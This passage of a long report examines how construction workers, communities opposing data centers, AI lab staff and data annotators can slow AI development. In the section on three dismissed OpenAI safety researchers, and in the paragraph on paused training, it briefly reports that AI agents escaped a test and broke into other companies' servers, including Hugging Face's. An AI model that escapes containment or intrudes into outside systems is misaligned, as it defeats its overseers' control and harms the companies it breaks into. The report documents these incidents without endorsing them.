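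Construction workers want new projects because their job ends when each one is finished. They also have less to fear from AI than office workers do, at least for now. Other unions are warier. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, wants employers to negotiate safeguards before they introduce AI, and the Communications Workers of America has spoken out against it. Both the Communications Workers and the IBEW, the electricians' union, belong to the federation, which makes it hard for the AFL-CIO to oppose data centers. Electricians who refused to build them would give up wages to protect other people's future jobs.

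### The Korean concrete strike

A dispute in South Korea tested how much leverage workers have during construction. Ready-mix concrete drivers around Seoul earned 75,800 won (about $55) per trip, excluding fuel, according to Herald Business. They wanted about 8,000 won more, and the concrete producers offered 1,500. The producers had at first refused to negotiate, partly because talks would amount to recognizing the drivers' union, according to Herald Business' *Mixer trucks in Greater Seoul set to stop operations June 8*. Of the union's 7,517 members in the region, 6,603 voted to strike.

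The strike began on June 8, 2026. The next day, the two sides agreed on an increase of 4,200 won, but Herald Business reports that members rejected it by 4,931 votes to 2,213. By June 11, all concrete pouring had stopped at the site in Yongin where SK hynix is building chip factories, and Samsung had canceled pouring at its site in Pyeongtaek, according to Asia Business Daily's *Both SK hynix and Samsung Halted... Crisis Hits Semiconductor Factories*. The strike delayed or halted pouring at 117 sites in all.

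The damage came quickly because builders can't stockpile concrete. Herald Business points out that they have to pour it soon after it is mixed. The losses also spread to companies that had no part in the dispute. Builders asked for the strike to be officially recognized as an event beyond their control, so that they would not owe penalties for finishing late (Seo (2026), in *Over 100 construction sites hit by ready-mix concrete transport strike*).

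Some of the disruption, however, came from blockades rather than withheld labor. Strikers blocked deliveries from two concrete plants in Pyeongtaek, which stopped concrete pouring at Samsung's site, according to Reuters' *South Korea concrete delivery halt threatens Samsung, SK Hynix chip plant work* (2026). If drivers had only stayed home, the strike might have done less damage there.

On June 14 the negotiators agreed on the same 4,200 won increase that the drivers had already rejected, but in a contract lasting only until February (Asia Business Daily's *KRCTU Reaches New 5.5% Increase Agreement... Will the Ready-Mixed Concrete Strike End?* (2026)). The drivers approved it the next day with 65.9 percent in favor, according to Herald Business. The strike lasted eight days and won a 5.5 percent increase, about half of what the union had asked for. By holding out after the first deal, the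 drivers gained an earlier chance to renegotiate but no more money.

The same drivers had done much better in July 2022, when a stoppage of a few days won them 24.5 percent over two years (Kim, in *Ready-mix Concrete Transport Union Reaches Transport Fee Agreement*). In July 2024 they went back to work after three days, with no raise. They had wanted one negotiation for the whole region but had to accept talks in 14 separate zones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ready-mix truck drivers withdraw strike... Transportation to resume from tomorrow*. Concrete was just as perishable in all three years, but construction was in a slump in 2026, which is one likely reason the raise was smaller. The producers said concrete shipments had fallen below their level in the 1997–98 financial crisis, so they had less money for raises and less business to lose in a strike.

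The strike probably had almost no effect on AI development. Existing fabs kept making chips, and builders can often make up eight lost days on a site that takes years to build. A much longer strike would have delayed future chip supply, but it would also have cost the drivers more income and given the government more reason to intervene.

### How a community can refuse

Residents who oppose a data center usually need a local government or a court to act for them. Most US local governments control land use through zoning, which sets out what owners may build where. If the zoning doesn't already allow a data center, the developer has to ask for a change or a special permit.

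| Decision | Who makes it | What a refusal does | How the developer can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special permit | City council or county board | Prevents construction on that land | Find land that already has suitable zoning, or sue |
| Water supply | Local utility or state agency | Removes a source of cooling water | Use a design that needs less water |
| Tax abatement | Local or state government | Raises the cost | Pay the tax or go elsewhere |
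| Moratorium | Local council or state legislature | Freezes new permits for a time | Wait, or build outside the area |
| Ballot measure | Voters | Blocks a project or sets rules for later ones | Campaign against it or challenge it in court |
| Lawsuit | Judge | Can cancel an approval | Appeal or apply again |

These refusals differ greatly in strength. Denying a tax abatement, which reduces or waives a project's taxes, only makes a data center more expensive. Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure in 2026 that requires their approval for large tax incentives, but a developer could still build without the incentive. A lawsuit can be much more powerful. In 2025 a Virginia judge canceled the rezoning for a huge complex in Prince William County because the county had not given proper public notice. Compass, one of the developers, has since withdrawn.

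Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. A developer can address some of these objections without building less computing power. But Fortune (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data center near their home.

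### Taxes and jobs

Supporters' best argument is tax revenue. Counties can tax the expensive computers in data centers, and the centers create little traffic and add no children to local schools. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, collects close to $900 million a year from them, which has helped it lower the tax rate on homes. A rural county with few other employers might reasonably accept noise and new power lines in exchange for that kind of money.

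Data centers create jobs mainly for construction workers. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2024 that a typical large data center employs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction, but only about 50 once it is running. A county that waives most of the tax to attract a data center may also gain little revenue, especially if the developer would have come anyway.

### Tucson's Project Blue

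Tucson, Arizona, shows how a developer can get around a refusal. In June 2025 the supervisors of Pima County, which surrounds the city, voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres of desert for a data center complex called Project Blue. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, promised to invest $3.6 billion, create 180 permanent jobs and generate $250 million in taxes over 10 years. Officials would not say who would use the complex, but the local news site Arizona Luminaria found a county memo naming Amazon's cloud business.

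The land was outside the city, and Beale wanted Tucson to annex it so that the city's water utility could serve it. The complex would have used drinking water at first and later treated wastewater, delivered through a pipeline Beale offered to pay for. Residents packed public meetings that summer to object to the secrecy and the demands on water and electricity. Business groups and some construction unions supported the project. On August 6 the city council voted unanimously against annexation.

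Beale kept its agreement to buy the county's land and switched to a cooling system that would not need a continuous supply of city water. In December, state regulators approved a contract for the local electric utility to supply the site. Improve the News' *Study* (2026) includes a photograph of a protester on May 28, 2026, outside a data center construction site in Tucson, probably the Project Blue site.

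The council got part of what opponents wanted, because the new design needs far less water. But it could not stop the project, since the county controlled the land and the state controlled the electricity contract. By refusing annexation, the city also gave up tax revenue and the chance to set conditions on the project.

### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure are building a data center campus called Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico. Its opponents have so far caused a longer delay, even though the county approved the project. In September 2025, Doña Ana County's commissioners voted 4–1 for up to $165 billion in bonds that exempt the project from property tax. In return, the developers promised the county $360 million over 30 years.

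The campus was to generate its own power from gas, so it needed state air permits. In November the developers applied for permits for two separate plants. Each would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after receiving about 7,155 public comments, they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a hearing. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and proposed fuel cells instead, which would emit about 37 tons.

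Fuel cells still need gas, and the only planned pipeline met objections from state and federal agencies. In March the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. In April FERC's staff objected that the pipeline company lacked clearance from the state's historic preservation office, and environmental groups asked to join the case. The company missed the deadline to resolve the staff's objection, and in May FERC began a full review. Oracle said in June that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis don't expect first power until 2029.

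If they are right, the delay will be very expensive. The developers also contributed to it by planning their power supply around permits they did not have and a pipeline that did not exist. Knuhtsen and colleagues think local opposition rarely stops a project this well funded, though it can add months to each permit and hearing.

### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Most news stories about the opposition use figures from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. The project sells reports on the political risks to data centers. Fortune and TechSpot report its figures for all of 2025 and for the second quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026. Relae, a climate services company formerly called Carbon Direct, and the news site Heatmap keep independent counts of stopped projects.

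| Reported by | Period | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune (2026) | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double* | July–September 2026 | Stopped (Relae) | 16 | $64 billion |
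| Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) | 2026 to early October | Canceled | Not given | Over $260 billion |

Data Center Watch's totals include both projects that have lost their permits and projects that are waiting for postponed hearings and may still open, perhaps only a few months late. Its first report separated the two and found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed, so less than 30 percent of the total by value had stopped. The share may have been similar in early 2026, when Fortune counted more than 20 cancellations in a quarter with 75 blocked or delayed projects.

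Relae's count is stricter and leaves out delays. Local governments formally denied seven of its 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Relae found only seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025 (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*), so cancellations are rising by this measure too.

The dollar values are much less reliable. Heatmap used public records and financial information, and its total is far higher than the other counts would suggest. Part of the difference may come from what each count includes in the price of a data center. A total that leaves out the computing equipment could be about a fifth of one that includes it.

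Some canceled projects may have been unlikely to open anyway. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argue that most had not ordered equipment or secured a grid connection. They also dispute a widely repeated claim that half of the US capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled. That claim was based on an estimate that only 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected that year were under construction, but their satellite images show that just two companies were building more than 5. Their forecast for the largest cloud companies' data centers at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts and has an interest in criticizing rival data, but announcing a data center is different from building one. Cancellations could still reduce capacity in 2028 or later, when early-stage projects would have opened.

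### Do blocked projects move?

Developers prepare for refusals by holding land in several places. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, they increasingly withdraw before a vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. They then apply again with a different design or move to a friendlier county. Building on unincorporated land, which lies outside any city, often requires fewer approvals.

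National figures suggest that much of the computing power planned for blocked projects gets built elsewhere, though nobody seems to have tracked every project. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* finds that construction starts are still rising steeply despite cancellations and moratoria. Construction Dive reports that the number of planned US projects tripled between March and August 2026. That figure may overstate the growth, because the same data shows operating projects more than doubling in those five months, which probably reflects better tracking as well as new buildings.

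Moving a project elsewhere still takes time. Construction in the major North American markets fell in 2025 for the first time since 2020 because of project delays (Innis, 2026, *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies*). By mid-2026 construction had recovered to a record, and Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia, but only 1.4 percent of data center space in the largest US markets was vacant (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). With so little spare space, a blocked project can leave its customer short of computing power for a year or more, even if the developer eventually builds elsewhere.

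Refusals would slow AI development more if many places refused at once. Data Center Watch found 843 opposition groups in 49 states in the second quarter of 2026, and more than half of the large projects it began tracking that quarter were blocked or delayed. But the places that refuse are not always the ones developers want. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, which the governor vetoed in April, but developers had planned less than 5 megawatts of capacity there. New York has a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers, which Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes as part of a trend toward restrictions before projects arrive. It covers a much bigger market than Maine's would have, but developers can still go to other states.

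### Who can overrule a town

Local governments in the United States get their powers from the states, which can take them back. When a higher level of government overrides local rules, lawyers call it preemption. A 2025 West Virginia law stops counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to large data centers certified by the state, so residents of Tucker County who oppose a data center near two small tourist towns have had to fight its state air permit instead.

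A small town can also lose its veto without any new law if a developer sues, because the town may not be able to afford the lawsuit. Saline Township, Michigan, refused in 2025 to rezone farmland for a data center now valued at $16 billion. The developer sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled, and construction soon began.

The federal government has gone less far. It can avoid local zoning by leasing its own land, and the Energy Department has offered sites in four states. In December 2025, President Trump called for a federal law to override many state AI laws, but he exempted state rules on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms. In September 2026, however, he said that communities that refuse data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data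 center projects*).

Preemption can also stop a town from accepting a data center, as New York's moratorium does. Some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium, which developers could not avoid by moving to another state. Their party takes control of Congress in January 2027, but a moratorium would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

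## Researchers and engineers at AI companies

The people who build AI models can refuse to do the work themselves, whereas residents who oppose a data center need a council or a court to block it. Since 2018, staff at Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have used petitions, protests and resignations to try to change what their employers do. Their quickest success came in 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together and got their chief executive back within two days. Campaigns against military work have achieved less.

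### Why researchers are hard to replace

The best AI researchers have very strong marketplace bargaining power. The Axios article *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition between labs in 2025 pushed pay packages for a few of these researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep such people.

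Much of what researchers know is tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and can't easily write down. Someone who has trained several large models may notice early that a training run is going wrong, or remember which promising ideas have already failed. A new hire with the same degree doesn't know these things. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, worries so much about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. Steinhorn's sources support a union there and have reason to stress how hard they are to replace, but the labs' pay offers suggest that employers agree.

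Researchers also have less reason to fear being fired, because rival labs are eager to hire them and they can often find another job quickly. Few chip workers or electricians could find new work as quickly at the same pay.

### What weakens their position

Stock gives researchers a strong reason to stay. Labs pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees gradually come to own them if they stay. An engineer who received $4 million in shares vesting evenly over four years would forfeit $3 million by quitting after one year. 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, summarizes New York Magazine's interviews with eight former lab employees and notes that a company may let leavers keep even vested shares only if they promise not to disparage it.

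A rival might replace the shares an engineer loses by leaving, but then the engineer would be building AI for the rival. The job market therefore helps researchers who want better pay or a different employer more than those who want AI development to slow down. Wealth can also help those who want a slowdown, since people who have already sold shares can live without a salary for a long time.

Most engineers are also much easier to replace than the famous, very highly paid researchers. If an engineer declines a task, a manager can give it to a colleague. Current and former Google employees told Fortune that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had eroded the leverage they had in 2018 (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

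Belief in a lab's mission can stop even worried researchers from refusing to cooperate. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that staff there understood the dangers well but thought they had to build powerful AI first because rivals would be less responsible. Anyone who believes this will expect that refusing would make the world less safe. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said about the risks but stayed.

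### Project Maven

In 2018, Google's staff won an early victory over the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for warfare, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

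The press reported that the contract was worth no more than about $15 million to Google at the time, though managers hoped it would lead to much larger deals. Google could give it up without losing much revenue, while the protest threatened its ability to recruit.

Despite the victory, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the software company Palantir. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, removed the pledge on weapons from its principles.

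### The OpenAI staff letter

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the board to bring him back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered Altman a job running a new AI group.

The following Monday, employees published a letter demanding that the board reinstate Altman and that all its members resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they might join him at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. The signers included Mira Murati, who had been interim chief executive until the board replaced her on Sunday night, and Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted to dismiss Altman.

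Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four remaining directors left the board, so the staff got nearly everything they had asked for without missing a day's work. Many of them also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened an upcoming sale of employees' shares that would have valued the company at around $86 billion.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

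Current and former Microsoft employees campaigned under the name No Azure for Apartheid for the company to end its contracts with the Israeli military. (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.) More than 1,500 employees had signed the campaign's petition by May 2025. Campaigners also interrupted company events, camped at the headquarters and occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of them.

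In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 it said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It kept its other Israeli military business.

The campaign had kept the issue in the news and under discussion inside the company, but the newspaper investigation was probably the more direct cause of Microsoft's decision. It gave Microsoft evidence that a customer had broken the company's ban on mass surveillance, and Smith credited the reporting when he announced the decision. The campaign is also weak evidence of what withheld labor can do, because its members mostly disrupted events and occupied space. Microsoft's decision may not have ended the surveillance.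 The Guardian reported that the intelligence unit planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud.

### Google's Pentagon deal

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees tried to repeat the staff's 2018 success by signing a letter that asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed a contract for the work anyway. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. Google maintains that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Critics reply that the contract has few enforceable limits.

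Refusing would have hurt Google much more than leaving Maven did. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar deals, so a competitor could have taken the work. Anthropic had held out for limits on how the military could use its models, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a "supply chain risk" and telling defense contractors to stop using its products. So Google's managers could expect that refusing would also put its other government business at risk.

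Some employees quit instead. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, left after urging the company for months to accept stronger restrictions, according to Kanchwala (*'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on power grids, stopped working the day after Google announced the deal. She used up her sick leave and holiday before formally resigning in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

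### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Other DeepMind staff in London are trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab. They began organizing in February 2025, after Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons. In the spring of 2026 they voted on whether to seek recognition, which would require Google to bargain with them as a group. Supporters won 98 percent of the vote, but only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) could take part, so the result is weak evidence of support among other staff.

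On May 5 the workers asked Google to recognize the CWU and another union, Unite, within 10 working days. They wanted Google to:

- stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI
- restore its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms
- set up an independent ethics body
- let individuals refuse to work on projects they object to on moral grounds

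According to WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, an employee said staff would likely also seek more openness about how customers use Google's AI and some assurance about layoffs caused by automation.

Some of these demands would be much harder for Google to meet than others. Ending Israeli military use could force Google to break a contract. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal from 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud services to Israel and may not shut them off or deny them to particular government bodies, according to Breese. Google says this work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. A right to refuse would be much easier to grant, because Google could give the work to someone willing. But if most of the people able to do a job used that right, Google might have to abandon the project while still paying those who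 refused.

Google declined on May 20 to recognize the unions voluntarily, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It offered to meet them through Acas, a public body that mediates workplace disputes. The two sides met several times without agreeing. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the matter to personnel staff, who treated it as "box-ticking". Google says it acted in good faith and listened to employees who wanted a union and those who did not.

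On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot if it finds enough support. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, gives no date for the committee's decision. As of December 1 the ballot had not taken place. Organizers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the office would vote.

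Nolan and Bot Mutiny report that the union would represent about 1,000 people, while Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. Steinhorn is probably counting everyone in DeepMind's London office, whereas the November application covers staff in product-focused roles. But she also writes that the union would negotiate for all 1,200, so the figures may be different estimates of the same group.

Even a clear win in the ballot might not give the union a say over military contracts. Google argues that the law limits bargaining to matters such as hours and holiday pay. If Google is right, staff would have to press their other demands through the union's membership and publicity, or by threatening a stoppage over working conditions.

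Another union, Prospect, may compete for members. Google agreed in November to let it recruit in its UK offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

### Research strikes

DeepMind's organizers have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The CWU told Nolan that such strikes were part of the campaign, but Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* reports only that staff were considering them. Nobody appears to have held one yet.

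A research strike would do little visible damage at first. Customers could keep using the current Gemini, and Google could ask researchers in California to take over some of the work. In the model of leverage, the buffer is long and substitution may be high. The loss would come later, if the next version of Gemini arrived behind schedule or performed worse than its competitors. That could be very expensive for Google, but it would be hard for managers to tell, or for the strikers to prove, how much of a delay the strike had caused.

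Engineers who maintain a running service could do damage sooner. Liguori told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their owners could not withstand strikes, though she did not think a strike was close. She is probably right that faults would build up if all the maintenance staff stopped work together, but a strike by only the London office would leave many of them at work.

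### Influence without a strike

Staff at OpenAI seem to have gained influence without stopping work. Curi reports that employees say they helped push the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized.

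The fear of losing researchers may explain part of this change, but AI companies had other reasons to make it. The public was turning against them, and some regulation had begun to look inevitable. OpenAI says it bases its policy positions on what it sees its technology doing.

Employees have had less success in slowing development itself. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at several frontier labs signed a letter to the US government calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)). The signers did not threaten to stop work. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training, partly because of such concerns, while they investigated cases of their models breaking into other companies' systems. But on August 28 OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than its best public one.

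### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

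Korbak, Balesni and Wang each describe a different reason for their dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

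In a joint letter published on October 8, the three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to bring outside safety auditors into the company, as it had promised, and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

OpenAI disputes this account. It says an investigation found a pattern of misconduct, that all three broke rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company agrees with the letter's recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said what information was involved. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) found no outside review that had tested either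 account.

All three had publicly raised safety concerns or called for a slower pace in September, so the timing makes retaliation plausible but does not prove it. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice president of research, also wondered publicly that month whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could discourage others from speaking, since employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid outside experts altogether. Wang urged staff to "take a stand", but they don't seem to have responded by threatening to leave as they did in 2023.

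### Why the 2023 letter worked so quickly

The table compares the main petitions and letters. The shares for Google and Microsoft are rough and based on each company's whole workforce, so they understate support among people who work on AI.

| Campaign | Demand | Signers | Share of staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Leave Project Maven | About 4,000 | About 5% | Google let the contract expire |
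| OpenAI, 2023 | Reinstate Altman, replace the board | Over 700 | Over 90% | Altman back within two days; most directors left |
| Microsoft, 2025 | End Israeli military contracts | Over 1,500 | Under 1% | Some services withdrawn |
| Google, 2026 | Refuse classified Pentagon work | Over 600 | Under 1% | Google signed the contract |

The signers made up more than nine-tenths of OpenAI's staff, and the company could not have replaced them. Without them, it would have kept its computers and models but few of the people who knew how to improve them. Firing them would have done the same damage as letting them leave. Google could have replaced all 600 of the 2026 signers, though losing some of them would have hurt it badly.

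The threat was also believable because Microsoft had promised the staff jobs, had plenty of computing power and already had rights to use OpenAI's technology. The staff could have held out indefinitely, since they would have kept earning salaries. Nobody made a similar offer to Google's signers, who had not threatened to leave.

The staff's demand also divided OpenAI's leaders. Most executives and investors wanted Altman back, and the board split when Sutskever changed his mind. The company lost almost nothing by giving in, and only the directors who gave up their seats lost much. At Google and Microsoft, by contrast, protesters were asking managers who were united to give up revenue and offend governments.

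The Maven petition may also have succeeded with only about 5 percent of staff because the contract was small and so easier to give up. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees' leverage had never been very direct, and had come from making controversial projects not worth continuing. That is harder to do with a contract that affects a company's whole relationship with the Pentagon.

The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff is weak evidence that researchers could halt a project their employer wants. If the staff had quit as they threatened, most would have kept building AI at Microsoft. They also used their power against a nonprofit board whose duty was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit.

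### Resigning alone and refusing together

A researcher who resigns stops contributing to work they object to and can usually speak more freely afterwards. But they lose their vote in a union ballot, their access to information and their chance to persuade colleagues. Liguori had been part of the DeepMind union effort before she left. One of the former employees in New York Magazine's article didn't want to take part, so he planned to quit and probably tell people, but he had no idea what to do after that.

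Scattered resignations are also easy for a company to absorb. Suppose 100 researchers oppose a project and the company needs six months to fill each vacancy. If they all quit on the same day, the company has 100 empty posts, but if one quits each week, it never has more than about 26.

A group that threatens to leave can bargain by offering to stay if the company agrees to its terms, but people who have already left have no such offer to make. OpenAI's staff never had to resign, and they would have had much less influence if they had left one at a time over the following year.

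Individual resignations can still do damage through publicity. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, Coxon's drew enormous attention to the risk of human extinction, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the days that followed. Liguori won a more concrete concession by publishing the clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred staff for life from criticizing the company. In November, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Google gave up little with this concession, since Liguori had found no other frontier lab with such a strict clause, and it kept the military contracts that had made her leave.

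## Data annotators and feedback contractors

Data annotators write, label and judge examples for AI models. They have much less choice of jobs than the best-known researchers working on the same models, who can move within weeks, often for more money. Some annotators have sued, joined unions or formed associations to demand better pay and mental health care. They have won some court rulings and a few raises, but there is no sign that they have ever delayed a model.

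### What annotators do

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent but not necessarily helpful, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI described using about 40 contractors to fix this in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It then adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

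This method makes extensive use of each worker's judgments. A person who ranks nine answers provides 36 comparisons, and the reward model can then score any number of new answers without more human help. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger.

| Task | What the worker does | How companies use it |
|---|---|---|
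| Labeling | Marks objects in images or describes each frame of a video | To train models to recognize them |
| Moderation | Sorts violent, sexual or hateful material | To remove posts and to train filters |
| Ranking | Picks the better of two or more answers | To train a reward model |
| Expert writing | Writes ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging others | To train and grade models on professional work |
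| Recording | Films everyday tasks such as housework | To train robots |

Social media moderators mostly remove posts rather than train AI, but the same contractors often do both, and moderators have taken their disputes further than other annotators.

### Numbers, pay and turnover

Nobody has a reliable count of annotators. Contractors often advertise how many people have registered with them, which is a poor guide to how many are working. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 不懂经. The company said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $1.5 million a day, and more than $85 an hour on average. If those figures are right, they work for Mercor about four hours a week on average.

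Pay is far lower in Kenya, where data labelers often earn just a few dollars a day, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Facebook moderators in Nairobi earned about $414 a month (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). Their employer, the contractor Sama, has said it paid four times the local minimum wage. In the United States, annotators complain of low wages, unpaid training and long waits for tasks, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the nonprofit TechEquity.

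Turnover is hard to measure because so much of the work comes in short projects. 不懂经 describes a writer, Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI and joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. Mercor paused it two days after she started and canceled it a few days later. The company soon offered her another project, with an introductory meeting on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

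### Why annotators are easy to replace

AI companies depend on annotators as a group but hardly at all on any one of them. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people ranking answers for a lab refuse to continue. If the contractor can recruit as quickly as Mercor recruited Katya, it may need only a few days to replace them. In the model of leverage, L would be high if every annotator stopped work, but substitution is close to 1 for any group likely to act together.

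The pool of possible replacements is also global. Sachenbacher's *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle* summarizes research by data workers in 13 countries on their own working conditions. The workers found that they were all isolated, that companies set workers in different countries against each other, and that established unions gave them little support.

Subcontracting makes it harder to know whom to put pressure on. A lab may hire a contractor that finds its workers through a smaller agency. Katya's managers told her only that she was working for "the client". Ahmad argues that this secrecy hides the points where workers could stop production. She contrasts AI with the garment industry, where unions have negotiated agreements with suppliers on reinstating workers and preventing sexual violence. Annotators who object to military AI also can't refuse to work on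 it if they don't know who the customer is.

Annotators often sign agreements that forbid them to discuss their work, so even talking about it with colleagues can be risky. Those who work through an online platform can lose their income the moment it closes their account, sometimes without learning why. Many are also independent contractors, who have fewer legal protections than employees.

A contractor that refuses work may not have much effect either. Sama's staff labeled graphic descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a safety filter for ChatGPT. Sama pulled out in February 2022, ending the contract early, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI still released ChatGPT that November, though this was only a partial test of refusal because Sama had already delivered some of the labels.

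### When Scale AI's clients left

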